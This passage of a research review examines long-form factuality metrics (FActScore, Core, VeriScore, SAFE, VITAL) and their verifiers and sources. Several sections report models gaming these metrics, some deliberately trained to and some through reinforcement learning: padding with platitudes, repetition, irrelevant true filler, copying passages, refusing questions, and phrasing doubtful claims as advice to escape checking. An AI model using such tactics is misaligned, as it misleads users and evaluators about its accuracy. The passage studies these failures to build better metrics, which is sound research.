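To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained models to exploit FActScore. They wrote examples about five people in two styles, one uninformative and one repetitive. In the uninformative style, they wrote that the footballer Adil Rami exists, can move and has some reputation. In the repetitive style, they said in twenty different ways that the actress Kalki Koechlin is Indian. Some repetitive texts also list alternatives where a fact is uncertain. They had Mistral-7B, a small open model, imitate these examples for other names, then fine-tuned Mistral and the much older GPT-2 on the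 results. Both models then wrote in these styles when asked for an ordinary biography.

Each cell in the table gives the score in percent without Core and then with it.

| Texts and metric | Mistral, normal | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.68 | 35.4 → 5.35 |
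| Biographies, Russellian prompt | 53.9 → 48.3 | 75.9 → 43.6 | 78.1 → 26.0 | 78.1 → 2.16 | 40.5 → 7.32 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.35 | 36.0 → 4.37 |
| Culture, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.41 | 72.7 → 1.00 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.68 | 80.7 → 1.22 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.23 | 87.3 → 1.76 | 49.5 → 0.0 | 39.5 → 0.07 |

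Without Core, GPT-2 scores 28 points higher writing platitudes than Mistral does writing real biographies. The Russellian prompt doesn't prevent this, because it splits text more finely but doesn't remove true but worthless claims. Repetition works less well for GPT-2 on biographies, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it.

With Core, normal texts score highest in every row. However, deduplication alone doesn't explain the size of some drops, such as the one from 78.0% to 21.9%. If a biography only restated one fact, the remaining subclaim should be correct about as often as the repeated ones were. Part of the reason may be that Core favors the most surprising version of a claim, which is also the most likely to contain a wrong detail. The lists of alternatives may also contribute.

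A second test combined padding with real errors. GPT-3.5 falsified about half of the supported subclaims from ordinary biographies, and the results were merged into new texts, followed by sentences from the tuned models. Fewer than ten added sentences were enough for the corrupted biographies to score higher on FActScore than the clean ones. Under Core, their score stayed fairly stable and never exceeded that of the clean versions.

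These experiments show that padding inflates the score and that Core stops the two kinds of padding it was built for, but not that 49.6% is a better estimate of Mistral's accuracy than 54.0%. Jiang and colleagues had no human labels of the right answer, which they consider hard to obtain, and tested only whether bad texts score worse than good ones. Errors by Core's entailment models can also affect its scores, although swapping among three such models barely changed the scores of ordinary biographies (correlations of 0.98 to 0.99).

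The medical results are the most worrying for practical use. Platitudes raised SAFE's score by only 0.2 points and repetition by 3.9, so there was little cheating to prevent, but Core still lowered the score of normal answers by 12 points. The paper does not explain why, and without human labels nobody can tell whether those answers were padded or Core discarded sound claims.

### What models learn without being told to cheat

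Jiang and colleagues taught their models the tricks. Whether ordinary training finds them unaided matters more, because developers use such metrics as rewards. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Their reward has three parts:

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer beats a reference answer}]$$

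*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims, both from VeriScore. The first part is almost exactly precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is a language model's judgment of quality and relevance. The experiments switched parts on and off to test how each one affects the trained model. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

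| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

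Rewarding precision alone made the answers more accurate but less liked. Adding a reward for detail improved both factual measures further, but the win rate fell again. The model was adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early run, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Core's rules against platitudes and repetition would not exclude these facts.

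The precision-only model in this table raised its score through irrelevance rather than brevity, since it gave more supported claims than the original. One reason may be the "+1" in the reward, which prevents division by zero but, as Amatya and colleagues point out, also favours longer answers at equal precision. At 70% precision, the first part of the reward is 0.64 for ten claims and 0.68 for forty. Answers did get shorter at an earlier stage of the same project, when the model was fine-tuned on whichever of ten sampled answers had the highest precision. Supported claims then fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

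The relevance reward partly fixes the problem. It restored the win rate and lowered precision by 1.6 points, but the judge in the reward and the judge in the evaluation both compare whole answers, so the model was trained fairly directly for the final test. The judges were different models, which helps, but no humans checked the results. The study used VeriScore rather than FActScore, though both give full credit to a supported claim that doesn't answer the question.

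Amatya and colleagues repeated this training with a tenth of the original steps and found true but irrelevant filler in 36% of the biographies. They did not reproduce most of the gain in precision, which may only reflect the shorter training. Other methods produced filler too, and removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

Models can also learn to write platitudes through reinforcement learning. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded the share of sentences that the passages supported. This reward resembles FActScore but scores sentences instead of atomic claims. Qwen3.5-9B learned to copy from the passages. Its reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, while its answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and its rate of correct short answers fell from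 45.5% to 27.6%. When the researchers added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, and the share of vacuous sentences rose from 21.5% to 67.4%. A vacuous sentence is one that the checker accepts given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

Their fix resembles Core but uses the question in place of the bleached claims. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it goes beyond the question, and the passages support it. In the median setting, this cut the error rate of self-written sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%.

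Rewarding recall alone causes the opposite problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that count how many checklist items an answer covers. The trained model covered more items but wrote longer and less accurate answers, and on medical questions a judge preferred them to the original model's only 10.6% of the time. The researchers' alternative counts a sentence towards precision only if it is both correct and necessary. Each checklist item has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so ten restatements get a tenth each. Combining this precision with recall raised the win rate to 68.0%. The method gives no credit to irrelevant facts, whereas Core lets them through unless its optional relevance factor is switched on. However, the method needs a checklist for every question.

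### When one claim matters most

Giving every claim equal weight lets padding raise the score, and it can also mislead when nobody is gaming the score. For *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 queries. The model then made two altered copies of every answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece falsified. In one falsified answer, Geronimo leads the Sioux instead of the Apache, and the rest of the paragraph is unchanged.

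After decomposition, the VITAL metrics use a language model to label each subclaim as vital, okay or less important for answering the query, regardless of whether it is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital subclaims that are supported. A stricter version flags the response if any vital subclaim lacks support.

| Measure (%) | Single-answer: original | Single-answer: falsified | Open-ended: original | Open-ended: falsified |
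|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.58 | 76.63 | 83.62 | 78.84 |
| VITAL precision | 72.81 | 48.73 | 82.69 | 75.40 |
| Answers that set off the alarm | 45.03 | 89.53 | 52.70 | 73.79 |

For questions with a single answer, getting that answer wrong lowers FActScore by 6 points and VITAL precision by 24. Most of the difference arises because VITAL precision counts fewer claims. The responses average about 22 subclaims, of which 4 or 5 are vital, so one error lowers the score by roughly 4.5 points when all subclaims count and by more than 20 when only the vital ones do. The labelling is the useful part of the method because it usually marks the falsified claim as vital.

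The alarm flags nine in ten falsified answers, but it also flags 45% of unaltered ones. Not all of these are false alarms, because GPT-4o makes mistakes of its own and nobody checked the original answers by hand. Still, if half of a batch were falsified, a third of the flagged answers would be unaltered.

Importance labels help much less with open-ended requests such as biographies, the task for which Min and colleagues designed FActScore. On these requests, VITAL precision falls by 7 points, compared with 5 for FActScore. A biography has no single key fact, and the model labels about 11 of its 29 subclaims vital. No form of precision detects omissions. Removing the key information from single-answer responses left FActScore at 82.75% but lowered VITAL's measure of recall, which uses a list of vital points drawn from source documents, from 52% to 27%.

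Discarding everything that isn't vital is a crude kind of weighting, and Wanner and colleagues leave open where finer weights should come from. They tried weights that decline steadily down a ranked list, but this assumes that each claim matters more than the next, which they consider usually false. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead fixes the weights in advance. Its benchmark, GAMUT, sorts the checks for each question into tiers and gives each tier a set weight, so many checks on background details can't outweigh a few critical ones. An omission scores zero and a contradiction scores below zero, so a cautious answer scores higher than a confidently wrong one.

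With fixed checks, adding safe claims no longer dilutes the errors, because the score doesn't depend on the number of claims in the text. But a false statement that none of the checks covers doesn't lower the score, whereas FActScore would at least count it.

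## Which claims can be checked, and against what

FActScore's automatic verifier labels each claim as supported or not supported, and every claim labeled not supported lowers the score. Such a claim may be a factual error, but it may also be true and missing from the source, an opinion that no source could settle, or too vague to check.

Min and colleagues sorted 30 claims from PerplexityAI's biographies that their annotators had marked as not supported.

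| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the claim | 43.3% | The fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2023 (Wikipedia has 2020) |
| Nothing on the whole page supports the claim | 23.3% | The actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934) |
| The claim is subjective | 16.7% | The achievements of the actor Chadwick Boseman will prove heroic |
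| The annotator made a mistake | 10.0% | Zamfir Arbore worked for *Românul* (the newspaper's page confirms it, but his own page omits it) |
| The claim is irrelevant | 3.3% | Little information about Zamfir Arbore is available |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 3.3% | The film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a first-time director (he won one) |

The sample is small, but fewer than half of its claims are directly contradicted by a sentence in Wikipedia. The remark about Boseman came from a journalist whom Wikipedia quotes, and PerplexityAI copied it without the attribution. With the attribution, it would have been a checkable claim about what the journalist wrote.

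The paper calls the second group "page-level contradictions", but often the page simply doesn't mention the claim. For Julia Faye that is strong evidence, since her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. Another claim in the group is that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charities, which a biography could easily leave out. How much a page's silence proves depends on how likely the page would be to mention the claim if it were true:

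$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{p\,(1-m)}{p\,(1-m) + (1-p)}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the claim is true before checking the page, and *m* is the probability that the page would mention the claim if it were true. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the page never mentions false claims. Suppose *p* is 0.7. If the page would list 95% of true film roles, a missing role has only a 10% chance of being real. If it would mention 20% of true donations, a missing donation has a 65% chance of being real, but FActScore gives both claims zero.

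### Leaving out what cannot be checked

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as those that "describe a single event or state with all necessary modifiers", such as the time and place. An example of an event is Jensen Huang founding Nvidia in California in 1993, and an example of a state is Westborough being a town in Massachusetts. The extraction prompt excludes opinions, hypotheticals, advice, instructions, stories and personal experiences. The extractor works on one sentence at a time but is also given up to three sentences before it, one after it and the user's question. It can therefore replace "he" with a name, which keeps some of the context that splitting would otherwise remove.

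SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extracts every claim, then rewrites vague references and removes claims it judges irrelevant. The extraction step produced trivia, overlapping claims, and the statements "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV".

Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare the claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore for 120 texts from eight sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and chatbot conversations. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of the 360 judgments, 19 of them hesitantly. But they had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. The comparison also left out SAFE's relevance filter, which might have removed some of the bad claims. In a separate test on five texts, however, the filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant.

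The number of verifiable claims per sentence varies greatly between kinds of text. In GPT-4's responses, VeriScore found 2.08 in biographies, 1.71 in explanations for laypeople, 0.92 in everyday chatbot conversations and 0.03 in stories. A metric that extracts every claim, verifiable or not, would search for evidence of fictional events and lower a story's score when it found none.

Leaving out such content avoids unfair penalties, but someone has to decide which content is checkable. Song and colleagues concede that their definition is a working one. They cannot say whether "Chuck Norris's victory solidified his reputation" describes one state or several events and states. Automatic filters also let uncheckable claims through. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract claims and check that each was objectively verifiable.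 Their three annotators still agreed that 175 of the 1,913 claims (9.1%) were impossible to evaluate.

Whatever the extractor skips also goes unscored. VeriScore can check the claim "Four tablets an hour is a safe dose", but it skips the instruction "Take four tablets an hour", even if the dose is dangerous. A model could therefore keep a doubtful statement from being checked by phrasing it as advice or opinion. F1@K discourages this a little, because skipped content doesn't count towards recall.

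### The case for and against Wikipedia

Wikipedia's main advantage as a knowledge source is that everyone can use the same copy. Min and colleagues' estimator searches the English edition of 1 April 2023, so later researchers can repeat the test with the same evidence. Judging claims against a named source also gives the verdict a clear meaning, even when the source is wrong.

Wikipedia also covers its subjects fairly well. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for evidence of 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people. They found support for only three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. However, everyone in their study had a Wikipedia page.

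Many subjects that people ask chatbots about have no Wikipedia page. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) collected 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from real chatbot conversations. For 52% of them, the web pages it gathered through Google did not include a Wikipedia page. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. Wikipedia covered 56.7% of the subjects. The paper also notes that Wikipedia's coverage favors men and the West and under-represents the Global South.

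FActScore's estimator searches only the subject's own Wikipedia page. In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), native speakers checked biographies written by GPT-4 and Gemini Pro in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, first against the subject's page in that language and then against all of Wikipedia in that language. Using the wider source raised the scores of both models in all three languages, by 3 points on average.

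The researchers also compared verdicts based on Wikipedia with verdicts based on the whole internet, for 32 people per language. The Bengali Wikipedia gave less accurate verdicts than the English one even for Bengali figures. But the Spanish edition was more accurate than the English one for people well known locally, so no single edition is the best source for everyone.

Short articles are part of the reason. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) rescored biographies from the 2023 human study using translated articles from eight non-English Wikipedias. The errors, measured as differences from the human labels, were larger with the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic editions than with the French, Spanish and German ones, and they shrank as the articles got longer. Combining articles from several languages also reduced them. The human labels were based on English Wikipedia, so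 a Korean article that correctly adds a missing fact could make the error larger.

Wikipedia also sometimes contradicts itself. In its article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer, the text gave 2009 as the year he became ambassador to the Holy See, but a table gave 2008. Inconsistencies like this caused about 5% of the disagreements between Min and colleagues' annotators. They are a small problem for biographies, but they violate the assumption that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate.

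### What web search changes

SAFE and VeriScore replace Wikipedia with Google Search, which covers far more subjects. VeriScore uses each claim as a search query and gives the verifier the titles, links and short extracts of up to ten results. Song and colleagues point out that Wei and colleagues applied SAFE to 38 topics but evaluated how well it judges claims only on FActScore's biographies.

Older verifiers detected false claims modestly better when they checked against web articles instead of Wikipedia. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) tested FActScore's method on 661 claims from ChatGPT's answers to varied questions. Using web articles raised the F1 score for detecting false claims from 0.42 to 0.47 with Inst-LLAMA and from 0.41 to 0.46 with GPT-3.5.

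Search still leaves many claims undecided. When people checked 320 claims extracted by VeriScore, the search results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for about 42%. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" label, so an inconclusive claim counts the same as a contradicted one.

They also took 15 inconclusive claims, read the full web pages and searched further. They confirmed one claim, found weak evidence against another, judged two too vague to check and could not resolve the other 11. Many claims outside biographies are hard to search for because they connect several things. One such claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the tigers and the period.

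Wang and colleagues had more success searching by hand. The passages their system retrieved were not enough to decide 222 of their 661 claims. Further searching showed that 125 of these were true and 76 were false, and left 21 undecided. About a third of the 222 were therefore false, compared with a fifth of the rest. Missing evidence is a sign that a claim may be false, but more than half of these claims were true. The shares may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers chose answers that were likely to contain errors.

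A wider source also contains more contradictions. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 unsupported claims from two models that search the web before answering, and traced 18% of them to conflicting web pages. For example, one page called a Microsoft researcher an assistant managing director, and another called her a deputy managing director. In a separate check of three other models, between 19% and 27% of the claims the metric marked as unsupported were not mistakes. The check didn't cover claims the metric marked as supported, so it doesn't show how many of those were wrong.

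### Separating "contradicted" from "not found"

Some newer studies report contradicted and undecided claims separately. The table compares two of them with VeriScore's human check. The last column, calculated from the other columns, shows the score when only supported and contradicted claims count.

| Percent of claims | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided | Impossible to evaluate | Supported, if only decided claims count |
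|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, human check | 55.0 | 2.8 | 42.2 | not extracted | 95 |
| Saeed and Razniewski, subjects on Wikipedia | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 | not extracted | 98 |
| Niwa and colleagues | 48.6 | 13.1 | 29.2 | 9.1 | 79 |

The same GPT-5-mini articles score 68% if undecided claims count as failures and 98% if they are excluded. If all the verdicts are right, the share of claims that are true could be anywhere from 68.4% (if every undecided claim is false) to 98.8% (if every one is true), a 30-point range that a single percentage doesn't show. Contradictions are more common in Niwa and colleagues' data, probably because their questions come from misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media.

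A third label is useful only if the verifier applies it correctly. Saeed and Razniewski had a human annotator check 99 of their automatic judge's verdicts, 33 each of supported, undecided and contradicted. The annotator labeled 37 claims as supported, 38 as undecided and 24 as contradicted, which suggests that the judge labeled claims as contradicted too readily.

The label also has no standard meaning. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that fact-checking benchmarks treat "not enough information" as one fixed category, although each benchmark chooses the evidence for it differently. The prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026), another metric for long texts, uses "not enough evidence" both for claims with an unverified part and for claims on which the sources conflict. This makes it hard to compare the shares of undecided claims from different studies. Other new metrics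 still have two labels. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained *VERIFASTSCORE*, a faster replacement for VeriScore, on VeriScore's verdicts, so it learned to merge the two groups as well.

Niwa and colleagues combine the breadth of the web with some of Wikipedia's stability. They accept evidence only from a published list of 1,397 domains, mainly those of governments, universities, companies and news organizations, and they exclude two fact-checking sites whose articles could reveal the verdict. Every label applies to a stated date, which matters because the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time. All annotators saw the same pages for each claim, and only two claims had no pages, so "not enough information" almost never means that the search found nothing. Labeling this carefully is expensive, at about $7.50 per claim, whereas Min and colleagues paid about $4 for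 a whole biography.

### Verifiers that disagree with each other

Two verifiers can reach different verdicts even when they read the same evidence. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five verifiers on 14 human-labelled datasets of claims and source documents. The two best, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (a small model built for this task), had almost the same average accuracy, at 76.2% and 77.4%, with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally.

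However, the two verifiers often rejected different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both rejected by the number that at least one rejected. For example, if each rejects ten claims and six are the same, the overlap is 6 out of 14, or 43%. The measured overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. Two verifiers may therefore produce different lists of a model's typical mistakes.

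Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar scores either. On one set of summaries, all five verifiers were 68% to 72% accurate, but three underestimated the share of unsupported claims and two overestimated it. Their rankings of systems were more reliable. Their scores were often wrong about whether a difference between two systems was statistically significant, but they never reversed a difference that was significant under the human labels.

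The verifiers also relied heavily on shared wording, tending to accept unsupported claims that reused the document's phrases and reject supported claims that paraphrased it. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely matched the source's wording. A score from such a verifier could favor a model that copies Wikipedia over one that paraphrases the same facts. Splitting long documents into chunks caused another bias, because a claim that combines distant parts of a document may not be supported by any single chunk. FActScore's verifier could have the same problem, since it receives only five passages of a page.

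These verifiers date from 2024, and Godbole and Jia did not test the full FActScore pipeline. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a high average accuracy would not show whether they do. Godbole and Jia advise users to compare a verifier with human labels on their own kind of text before relying on it. For verifiers that output a probability, adjusting the cut-off for "supported" on a labelled sample consistently brought the estimated error rates closer to those based on human labels.
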